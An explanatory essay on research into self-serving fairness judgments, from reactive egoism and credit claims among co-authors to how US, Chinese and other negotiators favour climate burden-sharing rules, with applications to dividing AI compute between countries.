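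*When we expect selfish behavior*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes experiments in which participants had to divide a scarce resource. Half of them said only how much it would be fair for them to take. The other half thought about what would be fair for the other parties, then wrote down a fair amount for everybody. Those who had considered the others called a smaller amount fair for themselves. But in one experiment, where the resource was high-quality chocolate chips for a cookie-baking contest, they then took more chips than the people who had thought only about themselves.

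Epley and colleagues call this *reactive egoism*. Thinking about other people's interests reminds us that they may be about to act on them. Someone who expects the other bakers to grab the chips has a reason to grab them first, even while sincerely believing it would be better if everybody took less.

This makes the missing comparison in the 1996 study more serious. Wade-Benzoni and colleagues measured how talk affected what people called fair, but in the chip experiment fairer judgments went together with greedier behaviour, so talk could in principle have increased the catch. The evidence that talking groups cooperate more makes this unlikely. Talking to a rival plausibly works better than imagining one, because a real rival can explain what he intends to do and offer reassurance, while someone who only imagines a rival may not trust him.

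Epley and colleagues found that the effect was weaker when people were cooperating. In a chapter from the same year, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups*, they argue that considering other people's positions prompts cynical assumptions about how they will behave, particularly in competitive settings. *From Glue to Gasoline*, a later set of experiments by other researchers, supports this. Perspective-taking encouraged helpful impulses when people were cooperating, but when they were competing it led them to behave unethically to avoid being exploited.

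Two further experiments support this pattern less clearly. In *Imagine-Self Perspective-Taking and Rational Self-Interested Behavior in a Simple Experimental Normal-Form Game* (2017), 404 people played a simple two-player game, about half of them after imagining themselves in the other player's position. Pairs who had done this were more likely to reach the outcome that two rational, self-interested players would reach. The paper connects this with reactive egoism, but it could also mean that perspective-taking made people better at predicting the other player's move rather than greedier.

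In *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation*, players bargained over who would join a coalition and how its members would split the proceeds. Players told to take the others' perspective approached more people with opening proposals and made more generous offers, but they were no more likely to end up in the coalition and earned no more. In an earlier study, people who took others' perspectives without prompting had done better. The habit may therefore help even if telling people to do it doesn't, or it may simply accompany other social skills.

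Listing the weaknesses of one's own case, the remedy that worked in the accident experiment, may avoid the problem because it directs attention to one's own arguments rather than to what the other side might be plotting. Nobody seems to have compared the two remedies directly.

### Considering who did the work

People often base claims about shares on who built something, paid for it or damaged it, and they exaggerate their own part in these too. When Ross and Sicoly (1979) asked married couples how much of various household tasks each of them did, the two answers added up to more than 100%. Vanity is one cause, but memory is another, since people are present for all of their own work and only some of other people's. They even overestimate their part in things that went badly, which vanity would not explain.

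Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006), in *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*, found that thinking about each colleague's contribution reduces exaggerated claims but can leave bad feeling. They wrote to researchers who had co-written academic articles with at least three authors, and 197 replied. Some stated what percentage of the work they had done. Others first wrote down their co-authors' initials and considered what each had contributed. The study multiplied each percentage by the number of authors, so that an equal share would be 100%. Those who thought only of themselves claimed 140% on average, and those who considered their co-authors claimed 123%. First and second authors replied more often than the rest, so the averages could exceed 100% without any exaggeration, but the difference between the two groups is still informative.

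Thinking about their co-authors did not, on average, make people more interested in working with them again. Among those who had thought about their co-authors, people who claimed more of the work tended to be less interested in another project with the same team (a correlation of −0.40). This relationship was much weaker among those who had thought only of themselves (−0.09).

Authors who claim a lot of credit may just be difficult people, so Caruso and colleagues went on to assign the contributions themselves. They had 136 Boston residents write essays in groups of four, with two members writing 15 sentences each and the other two writing five. Afterwards everybody rated how much they had enjoyed the group, on a scale from 1 to 7:

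| | Wrote 5 sentences | Wrote 15 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Thought only about own contribution | 3.65 | 4.15 |
| Considered each member's contribution | 5.12 | 3.65 |

After considering the others, the people who had done most of the work enjoyed the group much less than those who had done little. Most of the change was among the light contributors, who seem to have realised how much the others had done for them and felt grateful. The heavy contributors' enjoyment fell by only half a point.

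In another experiment, with 101 Harvard students, the change was among the heavy contributors instead. Caruso and colleagues asked some students to list three things they had contributed to a past group project and others to list ten. Listing ten is hard, so students who struggled to do it concluded that they hadn't contributed much. Those who listed three felt that they had contributed more, and considering the other members lowered their interest in working with the group again from 5.36 to 4.08, while the interest of those who listed ten hardly changed. The finding that heavy contributors end up less satisfied than light ones is therefore solid, but whether they also end up less satisfied than if they had never considered the other members varies from one experiment to the next.

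Unlike the problem with the chocolate chips, this one appears when people cooperate. Caruso and colleagues asked 70 people to recall either a project in which the whole group was recognised or one in which members competed for individual recognition. In the cooperative groups, after considering the others, people who claimed more of the work were much less interested in working together again (correlation −0.73). In the competitive groups they were, if anything, more interested (+0.32). Each correlation comes from fewer than 20 people, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the reversal makes sense. A colleague who did nothing has taken advantage of you if everyone shares the reward equally, but has helped you win if the prize goes to the best performer.

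Perspective-taking can therefore backfire in either setting. When people compete for something scarce, it makes them suspicious and they take more. When they work together for shared rewards, it makes the largest contributors notice and resent how little the others did, and those are the members whose departure would hurt the group most. Caruso and colleagues suspect that the resentment is milder where members are rewarded individually for their effort, as when an article lists its authors in order of contribution. If they are right, a country that pays most of the cost of a joint programme might put up with the others for longer if it were listed first.

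## American and Chinese students dividing climate costs

In the accident and fishery experiments, the researchers assigned roles at random, so any average gap between the plaintiffs and the defendants came from the role. Researchers can't assign nationality. If Americans and Chinese disagree about who should pay for climate change, they may be favouring their own countries, or they may have grown up with different ideas of fairness. In the second case, an exercise that reduces bias would do little to resolve the disagreement.

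The cultural explanation is plausible. Bian and Keller (1999) found that Chinese respondents were less likely than Americans to consider the fair option the best one overall. Bolton and colleagues (2010) found that Chinese shoppers minded more when a friend got a better price than when a stranger did, while Americans cared less about who the other buyer was.

### One cost under three labels

Kriss, Loewenstein, Wang and Weber (2011) tested the two explanations by hiding which countries were involved, a version of the veil of ignorance, which the economist John Harsanyi proposed and the philosopher John Rawls named. The participants were students at Renmin University in Beijing and Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and the main analysis covers 292 Chinese and 332 American citizens.

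Each student saw a graph of income per person for two parties, now and over the next 30 years. One party was rich and growing slowly, and the other was poorer and growing fast. Solving a shared problem would cost 1% of their joint income. The student moved a slider to divide the cost, from all on one party to all on the other, watched both income lines shift, and stopped at the division they thought fairest.

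Each student saw one of three versions, all with the same numbers. One named the United States and China and said the problem was climate change. Another called them "Country A" and "Country B" and disguised the environmental problem. The third was about two neighbouring farmers. No student knew that the other versions existed, or that students in the other country were taking part.

With the names showing, the Americans thought China should bear 41.7% of the cost, and the Chinese students thought 26.3%. With the names hidden, the Americans assigned 33.9% to Country B (China) and the Chinese students assigned it 33.6%. The two groups did not differ significantly over the farmers either. Knowing the names shifted each group's average between seven and eight points in its own country's favour. The whole distribution shifted, so the change was not due to a few extreme students.

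Kriss and colleagues also calculated how often a randomly drawn American and Chinese student could agree without either giving way, meaning that the American asks China to pay no more than the Chinese student already thinks it should. If both groups answered identically, this would be true of half the pairs. It was true of about 27% of pairs when the countries were named, 47.5% when they were called Country A and Country B, and 43.5% in the version with farmers.

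The paper suggests that agreement might be very frequent without the national bias. This seems optimistic, because two Americans drawn at random would also agree only about half the time. Hiding the names removed the disagreement between the groups but not the ordinary disagreement between individuals.

### Whether the labels hid too much

The unnamed versions removed the national interest, but they also removed climate change, so students could not draw on whatever they knew about each country's emissions. The slider model ignores past emissions, but a Chinese student who reads "United States" may still think of them, and an American student who reads "China" may think of its current emissions. The two groups may have answered differently partly because they had learned different things from school and newspapers.

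The foreign students at Carnegie Mellon provide some evidence on this. Thirty-one of them saw the named version, so they knew that the subject was climate change and which countries were involved. On average they gave China 33.2% of the cost, significantly less than the Americans did and significantly more than the Chinese students did. That is also very close to what both groups gave Country B. But the sample is small, and the foreign students who saw the unnamed versions gave the poorer party about 38%, so the close match may be luck.

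Other details also suggest bias. The slider started at a randomly chosen end. When it started at the end that favoured China, the Chinese students gave answers more favourable to China, but only when the countries were named. Among the Americans, very patriotic students favoured the United States more and Democrats favoured it less, but these differences disappeared when the countries were not named.

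The students had no opponent and earned a flat fee of 15 yuan or $5 regardless of their answers, so they had no tactical reason to skew them. But with no money at stake, they may have wanted to stand up for their country.

### Choosing a rule for money

*What is fair?* (Brick and Visser, 2015) reports a game that avoids some of these problems. Participants from the United States, the European Union, China, India and South Africa played for real money in groups that had to reach a shared target for cutting emissions. They chose among rules for dividing the cuts. Brick's thesis, *Behavioural Economic Applications to Climate Change Mitigation and Adaptation* (2014), where the study first appeared, lists four: equal emissions per head, an equal percentage cut for everybody, and two contribution rules that charge countries for their past or future emissions.

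In one treatment, participants represented their own country. In the other, they chose a rule before learning which country they would represent, which the researchers drew at random. Participants in the second treatment still knew that the subject was climate change.

Brick and Visser compared the treatments and found that American and Chinese participants used the contribution rules based on past and future emissions in line with their own interests. Counting past emissions is cheaper for China, which industrialised late, and counting future emissions is cheaper for the United States. The result covers only two of the five nationalities and two of the four rules. It also does not show whether participants were sincerely biased or acting tactically.

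Surveys outside the laboratory fit the same pattern. *A fair share* (2013) reports that Americans and Chinese asked to choose among four rules for sharing the cost of cutting emissions generally favoured the one that was cheapest for their own country. According to an earlier version, *A Fair Share* (2010), the Americans most liked a rule based on current emissions and least liked an equal right to emit per person, while the Chinese preferred a rule based on past emissions. Respondents always knew their own country, so the surveys alone could not rule out culture as the reason for the difference.

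### When one side's gain was the other's loss

Arguments about past emissions concern whether an earlier advantage creates a present debt. *Self-serving invocations of shared and asymmetric history in negotiations* (Dezső and Loewenstein, 2019) examined this question with students in Budapest who were not defending any country's interests.

Pairs of students first labelled simple pictures, for which each could earn 1,500 forints (a little under €5). In some pairs, a single coin flip decided which student got paid, so one won at the other's expense. In the rest, each student had a separate coin flip, and the analysis compares the pairs in which only one won. All the students then took a quiz that paid into a joint pot and bargained over how to divide it. If they failed to agree in three rounds, the pot shrank by a fifth and a random draw divided what was left.

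Before bargaining, the students stated what share would be fair, and they could earn a bonus if their answer was close to the average answer of neutral students. The first three rows of the table show how much of the pot people thought the loser should get beyond what the loser had contributed in the quiz.

| | One coin for both | Separate coins |
|---|---|---|
| Losers' view | 17% | 7% |
| Winners' view | 1% | 1% |
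| Neutral students' view | 23% | 2% |
| Pairs that failed to agree | 22% | 7% |

Losers felt that the winners owed them something, while winners thought the coin flip had settled the matter. When one coin had decided for both, the neutral students sided with the losers and favored giving them even more than the losers themselves did. When the coins were separate, the neutral students were close to the winners' view, and the losers asked for too much. The losers' claims were therefore self-serving in both cases, but roughly right only when one coin had decided for both.

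Dezső and Loewenstein estimate that the differing beliefs account for only about 28% of the extra failures to agree in the single-coin pairs. Some losers may have just wanted to get even.

For AI, this suggests asking whether a lead came at somebody else's expense. The part of the American lead in computing power that comes from decades of investment in chip design looks more like the separate coins, while the part that comes from refusing to sell chips to China looks more like the single coin. American officials can reply that their chip industry's success, unlike a coin flip, is not pure luck, and that they restricted sales for security reasons. Neutral judges might well accept some of this, since people generally think earned advantages deserve more respect than lucky ones.

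### Arguing from the past without a deadlock

Past responsibility does not always undermine cooperation. In *Climate Change Negotiations Under the Shadow of History* (Banuri, Nguyen and Sergenti, 2025), 212 British university students decoded words for tokens. "Rich" players started with more tokens and earned twice as much per word. The students then formed groups of two rich and two poor players. Groups that had earned more than average from the decoding faced a 90% risk of a disaster that would cost every member 200 tokens. Members could chat for two minutes and then pay to reduce the risk. Only some students learned that their own earlier work had caused the danger.

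| Average payment | Cause hidden | Cause revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Poor players | 50.5 tokens | 37.6 tokens |
| Rich players | 96.1 tokens | 122.2 tokens |
| All players | 73.6 tokens | 79.7 tokens |

The remaining risk of disaster hardly changed (43.5% against 41.5%), but the chat became more hostile. Banuri and colleagues conclude that appealing to historical responsibility works for poor countries. The evidence that poor players paid less is stronger than the evidence that rich players paid more, which is only marginally significant once the analysis accounts for repeated choices by the same people.

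*Information about historical emissions drives the division of climate change mitigation costs* describes a similar effect in a game with two generations, where the second inherits the wealth that the first created by polluting. Players tended to divide the costs in proportion to past emissions when they knew where their wealth came from, and evenly when they did not.

The bargaining rules may explain why the Budapest pairs reached deadlock and the British groups did not. In Budapest a deal needed the consent of both students, so one who was angry about losing out could block it. In the British game each player decided alone how much to pay, and a rich player could make up for a poor player who paid less. A treaty on compute would be more like the Budapest game. The British students could also talk to each other. In a game by Kline and colleagues (2018), where players could not talk and half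 of them had to wait while the others got rich, the latecomers contributed much less and their groups had more trouble averting disaster.

### How far this carries over to AI

The slider experiment is relevant to AI because the United States and China are also the two leading AI powers. If their students' ideas of fairness converge when the countries are not named, a dispute between the two over chips need not reflect a cultural difference about what is fair. The experiment is weaker evidence about the people who would negotiate, because the most patriotic American students were also the most biased, and governments do not usually choose unpatriotic negotiators.

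Real negotiators also cannot hide the identity of a leading AI power. Everyone would recognize the countries in a proposal about "Country A", which designs most of the world's advanced chips and restricts their sale to "Country B". Kriss and colleagues do not propose their method as a tool for climate talks either.

People can still reason as if they did not know their own position. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people during the COVID-19 pandemic whether scarce ventilators should go to younger patients first. Older participants opposed this policy, but favoured it when asked what they would want if they did not know whether they were young or old. A second study with 1,276 people found the same result. However, participants were giving opinions about a hypothetical policy, and a minister who does this exercise will still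 know which country she represents when she signs an agreement.

The exercise also leaves open what odds people should assume of ending up in each position, and that choice goes a long way towards deciding how compute is divided. In the earlier example, Ardia has 50 million people, Belmar has 200 million, and they have a shared limit of 500 units. Somebody with equal odds of being either country's leader could reasonably want 250 units each. Somebody with equal odds of being any one of the 250 million people is four times as likely to be from Belmar, and would lean towards an equal split per head.

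There is little direct evidence on AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. People in the leading countries may see less to gain from sharing control, but cultural differences could also explain the results, and the study did not hide respondents' nationalities. The proposals also did not cover how to divide costs or gains.

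The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* (2026) surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries about sharing the gains from AI. Of these, 46% said that AI's benefits should be shared because AI is built on shared human knowledge, and 32% because it displaces jobs. The first reason resembles the single coin, in that everybody helped to produce something that a few companies now profit from. Asked where a global AI fund should start, 64% chose the poorest regions, even if AI had not caused their poverty. The respondents were mostly young internet users, and the fund was hypothetical.

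Neither study asked people to split anything between named countries, and no 2025 or 2026 study appears to have done so for AI. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Kriss and colleagues paid their 721 students about $2,800 in total.

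## Climate negotiators and the fairness rules their countries favour

Unlike the students in the slider experiment, who had nobody to persuade, governments at a climate summit argue for a fairness rule partly to change what other governments will accept. In 2007 Lange and colleagues modelled how such arguments could shift a settlement. They compared the model's predictions with a 2004 survey that asked people working on climate policy which rules each main negotiating bloc seemed to favour.

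### How a fairness argument shifts a bargain

In the model, several parties divide the gains from an agreement that needs everyone's consent. Without fairness arguments, each party's share of the gains equals its share of the total bargaining power. If A has three-ninths of the bargaining power, B has one-ninth and C has five-ninths, they get 33%, 11% and 56% of the gains.

The same result can be pictured as a tug of war. Each party pulls towards a larger share for itself with a force equal to its power divided by the share it already has, so a party pulls harder the less it has. The bargain settles where all the pulls are equal, and at the shares above each pull is 1.

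A fairness rule that has some support changes the pulls:

pull = power ÷ present share + support for the rule × (share under the rule − present share)

A party gains influence from a rule that would give it more than it has now and loses influence from one that would give it less. If several rules have support, each adds its own term to the calculation.

Lange and colleagues let A choose between a rule that splits the gains equally between A and B and one that splits them equally between A and C. Suppose A puts a support of 1 behind the A-and-B rule. C holds 56% of the gains and would get nothing under this rule, so C's pull drops from 1 to 0.44, while A's rises to 1.17 and B's to 1.39. Gains then move from C to A and B until all three pulls are equal again, at about 0.93.

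| Rule with support | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 11% | 56% |
| Half to A, half to B | 40% | 18% | 41% |
| Half to A, half to C | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| 30% to A, 70% to B | 34% | 24% | 42% |

Both half-and-half rules promise A the same share, but A gains more from the one that leaves out C, because C is the stronger rival. If all three had equal power, A would do best to support both rules equally, which would give it about 38%, compared with 37% from supporting only one. Supporting only one rule takes the whole gain from a single rival, which resists more the less it has left.

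The last row uses a rule that is not in the paper to illustrate the paper's most surprising result. The rule awards A only 30%, less than the 33% A would get if nobody mentioned fairness. Yet A ends up with about 34.5% by supporting it, because the rule takes far more from C than from A, and A gets some of what C loses. This can happen only with three or more parties. With two, a party should back the rules that award it more than it has.

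If support for a rule grows without limit, the parties end up with exactly the shares it prescribes, unless those shares would leave somebody worse off than having no agreement. Lange and colleagues doubt that any climate rule could gain that much support. A strict equal-per-head rule would probably leave industrialised countries with a net loss, and they have other respectable rules to argue from.

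The model leaves out how an argument persuades anybody, and Lange and colleagues call this part of the bargaining a "black box". In the model, an argument also has the same force whoever makes it, so the United States could move the outcome by praising a rule that saves it billions just as much as a neutral country could. In practice, listeners may well discount self-interested praise, since the survey found that nearly everybody noticed the motive.

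### Costs and perceived support

Lange and colleagues tested whether governments argue in this way by comparing each rule's cost to each bloc with the bloc's support for it. They estimated the costs for 2020 with POLES, a model of the world's energy markets. To learn which rules each bloc supported, they e-mailed 1,695 people in 2004 and received 230 replies. They had found the addresses in United Nations documents, such as lists of participants in climate workshops.

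Respondents rated how strongly four blocs favoured each rule. The blocs were the European Union, Russia, the United States, and the G77 and China, a group of about 130 developing countries that negotiates as one. In the table, the first figure is the rule's projected cost, as a percentage of the bloc's income, if the world cut emissions by 15%. The second is the share of respondents who thought the bloc favoured the rule to a high or very high degree. The projected costs come from *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2009), a revised version of the study.

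| Rule | European Union | G77 and China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per head | 0.334; 40% | gain of 0.423; 60% | 0.749; 31% | 0.687; 36% |
| Existing share | 0.064; 51% | 0.042; 29% | 0.047; 54% | 0.072; 61% |
| Contribution | 0.044; 78% | 0.055; 61% | 0.081; 43% | 0.062; 41% |
| Ability to pay | 0.056; 56% | 0.056; 66% | 0.056; 53% | 0.056; 30% |

The European Union and Russia fit the theory perfectly. Respondents thought each party gave the most support to the rule that was cheapest for it and less support as the cost rose, with equal shares per head last.

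The United States fits the pattern less well. Respondents thought it cared most about the existing-share rule, which was only its third cheapest, and least about ability to pay, which was its cheapest. But the costs of the three cheapest rules differ by less than 0.02% of American income, too little to expect an exact ranking. The low cost of ability to pay also depends on a forecast by Lange and colleagues that the American share of world income would fall from 21% in 2002 to 19% in 2020, while the developing bloc's share rose from 39% to 49%. An American official who judged the rule by incomes at the time would have found it more expensive.

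The developing bloc hardly fits the theory. Equal shares per head would have gained it 0.42% of its income, but respondents thought it slightly preferred ability to pay and contribution, the rules that cost it the most. Lange and colleagues suggest that respondents may have had past emissions in mind. If the contribution rule counts all emissions since 1860, it costs the bloc 0.030% of income instead of 0.055%. The rule's definition named no period, so this explanation may be right, but it also makes the theory harder to refute. When respondents had to name the bloc's single most important rule, the largest group (37.9%) chose equal shares per head.

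In the 2009 version, Lange and colleagues tested whether a rule's cost was statistically linked to its perceived support. They found a clear link for the European Union, Russia and the United States, and none for the developing bloc. For the first three, equal shares per head cost at least five times as much as any other rule, so that rule probably accounts for much of the result.

The respondents also thought the European Union favoured the need exemption for poor countries, which was not in its interest. Of all respondents, 53.3% saw strong European support for it, against 34.0% for Russia and 29.9% for the United States. Developing countries were on course to produce nearly half of the world's emissions in 2020, so exempting them under the contribution rule would roughly double the bill for everyone else. By the study's own figures, the European bill would still be fairly small, rising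 from about 0.04% of income to 0.09%, while the American one would rise from 0.06% to 0.12% and the Russian one from 0.08% to 0.16%.

Lange and colleagues count Europe's support for the exemption as a departure from self-interest. Their own model also allows a self-interested explanation, since the exemption costs Europe something but costs its two industrial rivals more. They had expected this motive to lead Europe to support equal shares per head instead. They projected that Europeans would emit about 2.5 tonnes of carbon each in 2020, twice the world average but well below the American 6.0, so the rule would hurt Europe and hurt the United States much more. But respondents thought Europe liked this rule least.

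### Who sees self-interest in whom

Respondents also said which reasons played an important part in each bloc's choice of its main rule. Of all respondents, 93.5% cited material self-interest for the United States, 88.9% for Russia and 86.1% for the developing bloc, but only 62.7% for the European Union. For the EU, 87.9% cited the public's concern for fairness and 83.1% a wish to make the negotiations easier. The EU backed the rules that suited it best, yet respondents still saw it as fairly public-spirited. Lange and colleagues suspect that it earned this reputation by supporting the exemption.

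People were also kinder to their own side:

| Share who saw self-interest as important in the position of | Respondents from the EU | Respondents from the developing bloc |
|---|---|---|
| the developing bloc | 96.8% | 75.3% |
| the European Union | 51.9% | 70.8% |
| Russia | 93.5% | 81.7% |
| the United States | 96.9% | 90.8% |

Few respondents had a personal stake in the Russian or American position, so the last two rows help to interpret the others. Europeans were more likely than people from developing countries to cite self-interest in both cases, by 12 points for Russia and 6 for the United States. This general tendency could explain part of the 21-point gap for the developing bloc, but it cannot explain why Europeans were 19 points less likely to see self-interest in Europe's own position.

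Europeans and people from the developing bloc were sometimes explaining different rules, because each respondent gave reasons for the rule they thought mattered most to a bloc. Among Europeans, 47.7% said the developing bloc cared most about equal shares per head, which would have earned it a great deal of money. Among people from the bloc, 22.8% said this and 36.7% named the contribution rule. Some of the disagreement about the bloc's motives may therefore be disagreement about which rule it favoured.

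Lange and colleagues controlled for this in 2009 and still found that people were less likely to attribute their own region's position to self-interest, and more likely to attribute it to concern for fairness. But the effect disappeared in a different statistical model, which the researchers consider less reliable, and they describe the evidence as weak.

They also found that people thought better of any bloc that backed the rule they personally preferred. They were more likely to say that the bloc wanted to help the negotiations along, and less likely to say that industry had pressured it into its position. Respondents who had negotiated at a climate summit were also less likely to blame industry, either because they knew more about how blocs reached their positions or because they did not like to think that industry had shaped their work.

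Respondents saw blocs that backed the contribution rule as less self-interested than others, and they tended to attribute support for existing shares to industry. A bloc that would do about equally well under either rule can therefore improve its image by backing the contribution rule.

Most respondents saw self-interest in their own bloc's position, including three-quarters of those from developing countries and half of the Europeans. By contrast, the bargainers whom Babcock and Loewenstein warned about bias expected only their opponents to be biased. People presumably find it easier to admit that their government is selfish than that they are.

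### Reputations and stated positions

The survey measured what people *thought* each bloc wanted. This matters most for the United States and Russia, where only 4.3% and 0.9% of the respondents lived, so nearly all the evidence about those two countries comes from outsiders. A respondent who believes that governments follow their interests may see that a rule would be costly for Russia and assume that Russia opposes it. Costs and perceived positions would then match even if costs had no influence on the Russian government's actual position.

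Only about one in seven of the people contacted replied, but those who did lived in much the same places as those who did not. In the 2009 version, 36.1% of both the respondents and all the people contacted lived in the European Union, while 34.3% of the respondents and 32.4% of all the people contacted lived in the developing bloc. Similar locations do not show that the two groups held similar views, and only 18% of the respondents had negotiated at a summit.

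Two later studies avoid the problem of reputation by looking at what governments wrote. Tørstad and Sælen's *Fairness in the climate negotiations* (2017) counts how often countries appealed to responsibility for the problem, to capability and to rights or needs in their submissions before the 2015 Paris summit. Climate Strategies' summary of the study, *Fairness in the eyes of parties to the Paris Agreement*, reports that Australia, Canada, Russia and the United States each cited capability in more than three-quarters of their references to fairness. Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia mostly cited responsibility.

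The best predictor of a country's view was whether the 1992 climate convention lists it as developed. Developing countries wanted to keep that list and developed countries wanted to drop it, which fits self-interest, since only developed countries had individual targets under the Kyoto Protocol. But a country's past emissions and capacity to pay, which determine what it would owe under the contribution and ability-to-pay rules, were not the main predictors. Governments seem to have argued more for a legal category that protected them than for a burden-sharing formula.

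*Fairness conceptions and self-determined mitigation ambition under the Paris Agreement* goes further and reports no evidence that countries advocate whichever principle would give them the largest share of emissions. This counts against a simple version of the theory, in which governments always ask for as much as possible. A shrewd government, however, might push a less profitable rule that others might accept. The developing bloc would have gained enormously from strict equal shares per head, but Lange and colleagues thought that transfers on this scale had no chance of acceptance.

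None of these studies can distinguish sincere bias from tactics. The 2007 paper assumed that the arguments were purely tactical. In the 2009 version, the same researchers changed "self-serving" to "self-interested" in the title, because "self-serving" suggests sincere bias, which their data could not show. They also left out the bargaining model and the need exemption, and lowered the reported number of people contacted to about 1,500, since some had more than one e-mail address. The survey answers did not change.

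A further version appeared in a journal in 2010. *Negotiating Weights for Burden Sharing Rules among Heterogeneous Parties* (Kesternich, Löschel and Ziegler, 2014) summarises that version as finding that the European, Russian and American positions are fully consistent with self-interest and that only the developing bloc deviates. This seems too strong for the United States, because respondents perceived the least American support for the rule that would have cost the country least.

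### Whether delegates would accept a mix of rules

If every bloc has its own favourite rule, negotiators might do better to combine several rules than to choose one. Kesternich, Löschel and Ziegler (2021), in *Negotiating weights for burden sharing rules in international climate negotiations*, tested whether delegates would accept a combination. They wrote to 5,840 people, mostly delegates to the 2010 and 2011 climate summits in Cancún and Durban, and 498 took part. The analysis covers the 329 participants, from 112 countries, who answered the relevant questions.

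The delegates divided 100 points among seven rules, or an alternative of their own, according to how much each should count in sharing out emission cuts. One contribution rule used current emissions and another used emissions since 1990. Two similar "consumer-pays" rules counted the emissions caused by what a country consumes, wherever the goods are made.

| Average weight | European Union | Other industrial countries | Brazil, China and South Africa | Other developing countries |
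|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per head | 20.3% | 19.1% | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| Existing share | 7.2% | 10.8% | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Ability to pay | 15.5% | 15.5% | 15.2% | 11.7% |
| Contribution, current emissions | 20.3% | 15.3% | 14.0% | 19.8% |
| Contribution, since 1990 | 12.5% | 11.9% | 21.2% | 24.7% |
| Consumer pays, both versions | 22.7% | 23.0% | 27.5% | 21.7% |

Fewer than 3% of the delegates put all their points on one rule, and more than 80% spread them over at least four. Kesternich and colleagues interpret this as a general willingness to make concessions. Delegates from richer countries chose fewer rules.

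Some of the weights look self-interested. Brazil, China and South Africa, whose emissions were growing fast, gave current emissions significantly less weight than other developing countries did. In the 2014 version, 38.6% of the European delegates gave emissions since 1990 no weight, compared with 4.3% of delegates from the large group of other developing countries.

Equal shares per head showed the opposite pattern. The Europeans gave this rule about twice as much weight as delegates from developing countries, although in the earlier cost projections it was by far the most expensive for Europe and brought the developing bloc a large gain. Kesternich and colleagues point out that emissions per head had been rising in countries like China and falling in much of Europe, which makes the rule less attractive to countries like China. The survey asked delegates what *should* count, and their own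 views may differ from the positions they defend at a summit.

The delegates came closest to agreeing on ability to pay. Among the blocs in the table, the highest and lowest average weights for this rule differed by 3.8 points, compared with 11.1 for equal shares per head and 12.8 for emissions since 1990. The weights for existing shares were just as close, but the small island states, which the table leaves out, gave that rule 16.6%. The industrial countries outside the European Union gave ability to pay slightly more weight than the developing countries did, though the evidence for this difference is weak. In 2014 Kesternich and colleagues concluded that debates about need would go better than debates about blame. That seems reasonable, since a rich country can agree to pay more without admitting fault.

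Delegates who spread their points may not have been making a concession, because the form of the question encourages spreading. People given 100 points to divide among seven sensible rules will tend to give something to each, and 41% of the delegates gave points to exactly seven of the eight options. An even split over the seven rules would give each about 14%, and the averages for the whole sample all lie between 10% and 19%.

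The other reason comes from the bargaining model, in which a purely tactical party may also support more than one rule, as A does when its rivals are equally strong. But such a party would give no points to a rule that hurts it more than its rivals, and many delegates gave points to rules that looked bad for their own countries. The survey is therefore some evidence of flexibility, although the delegates gave up nothing by answering it.

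Parties to a mixed rule can still disagree about the weights. In the example of Ardia and Belmar, which share a limit of 500 units of compute, Belmar gets 400 units under the equal-per-head rule and 100 under the existing-share rule, so every ten points of weight on equal shares per head is worth 30 units to it. If Belmar wants a weight of 70% and Ardia offers 30%, they are 120 units apart. That is less than the 300 units between the pure rules, and they can bargain towards a weight in the middle without either abandoning its principle. Kesternich and colleagues do not claim to know which mix would win, because they did not assess how the main parties' bargaining positions might differ or what procedure would lead to an agreement.

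The European Union has used a mix of rules in practice. Before the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, it pledged to cut its total emissions by 10% and then had to divide the cut among its members. Kesternich and colleagues describe a Dutch proposal that applied equal shares per head to household emissions and existing shares to heavy industry, and set quotas for renewable energy in electricity generation. This formula helped the members agree on a division, though the final shares differed from it. They also started from an agreed total, which helped. When negotiators proposed setting a collective target for the whole world first and national shares later, governments refused to ratify anything before they knew their own share.

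## Climate pledges that countries judge fair themselves

After more than twenty years of arguing over who should cut emissions by how much, governments stopped looking for a formula. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and explains in writing why it considers that target fair.

### From one principle to separate pledges

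In the 1992 climate convention, governments promised to act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". The legal commentary *Common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities* splits the phrase into a duty that all states share and a need to decide how much of it each state should bear. No climate treaty lists the criteria for deciding each state's share. "Responsibilities" suggests the contribution rule and "capabilities" the ability-to-pay rule, so governments could sign without agreeing on which rule applied.

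In 1997, Brazil proposed that industrialised countries divide their emissions cuts according to how much each one's past emissions had warmed the planet. The rule suited Brazil because it had industrialised late, though less so if the count includes deforestation.

The United States Senate took the opposite position that July. *Social-psychology, equity and climate change negotiations* (Klinsky, 2014) recounts that senators told the government to reject any treaty that would hurt the American economy, and any that limited American emissions without setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries. They presented this as fairness between economic competitors. They had a point, because developing countries' emissions would go on warming the planet even if rich countries stopped emitting altogether. Developing countries must therefore cut at some stage, but that doesn't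 settle when they should start or who should pay.

Negotiators adopted the Kyoto Protocol that December, with targets for industrialised countries only, and the United States never ratified it. The first targets ran until 2012, and governments met in Copenhagen in 2009 but failed to agree on what would follow. Anderson, Bernauer and Balietti (2017), in *Effects of fairness principles on willingness to pay for climate change mitigation*, mainly blame the dispute over whether to divide costs by past emissions or by financial capacity. The second rule would have required China and India to share the costs. The conference did prompt countries to announce their own pledges.

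When governments launched talks on a new climate treaty in Durban in 2011, they left equity out of the mandate. But they also agreed that the treaty would come under the 1992 convention, so the convention's principle of equity still applied.

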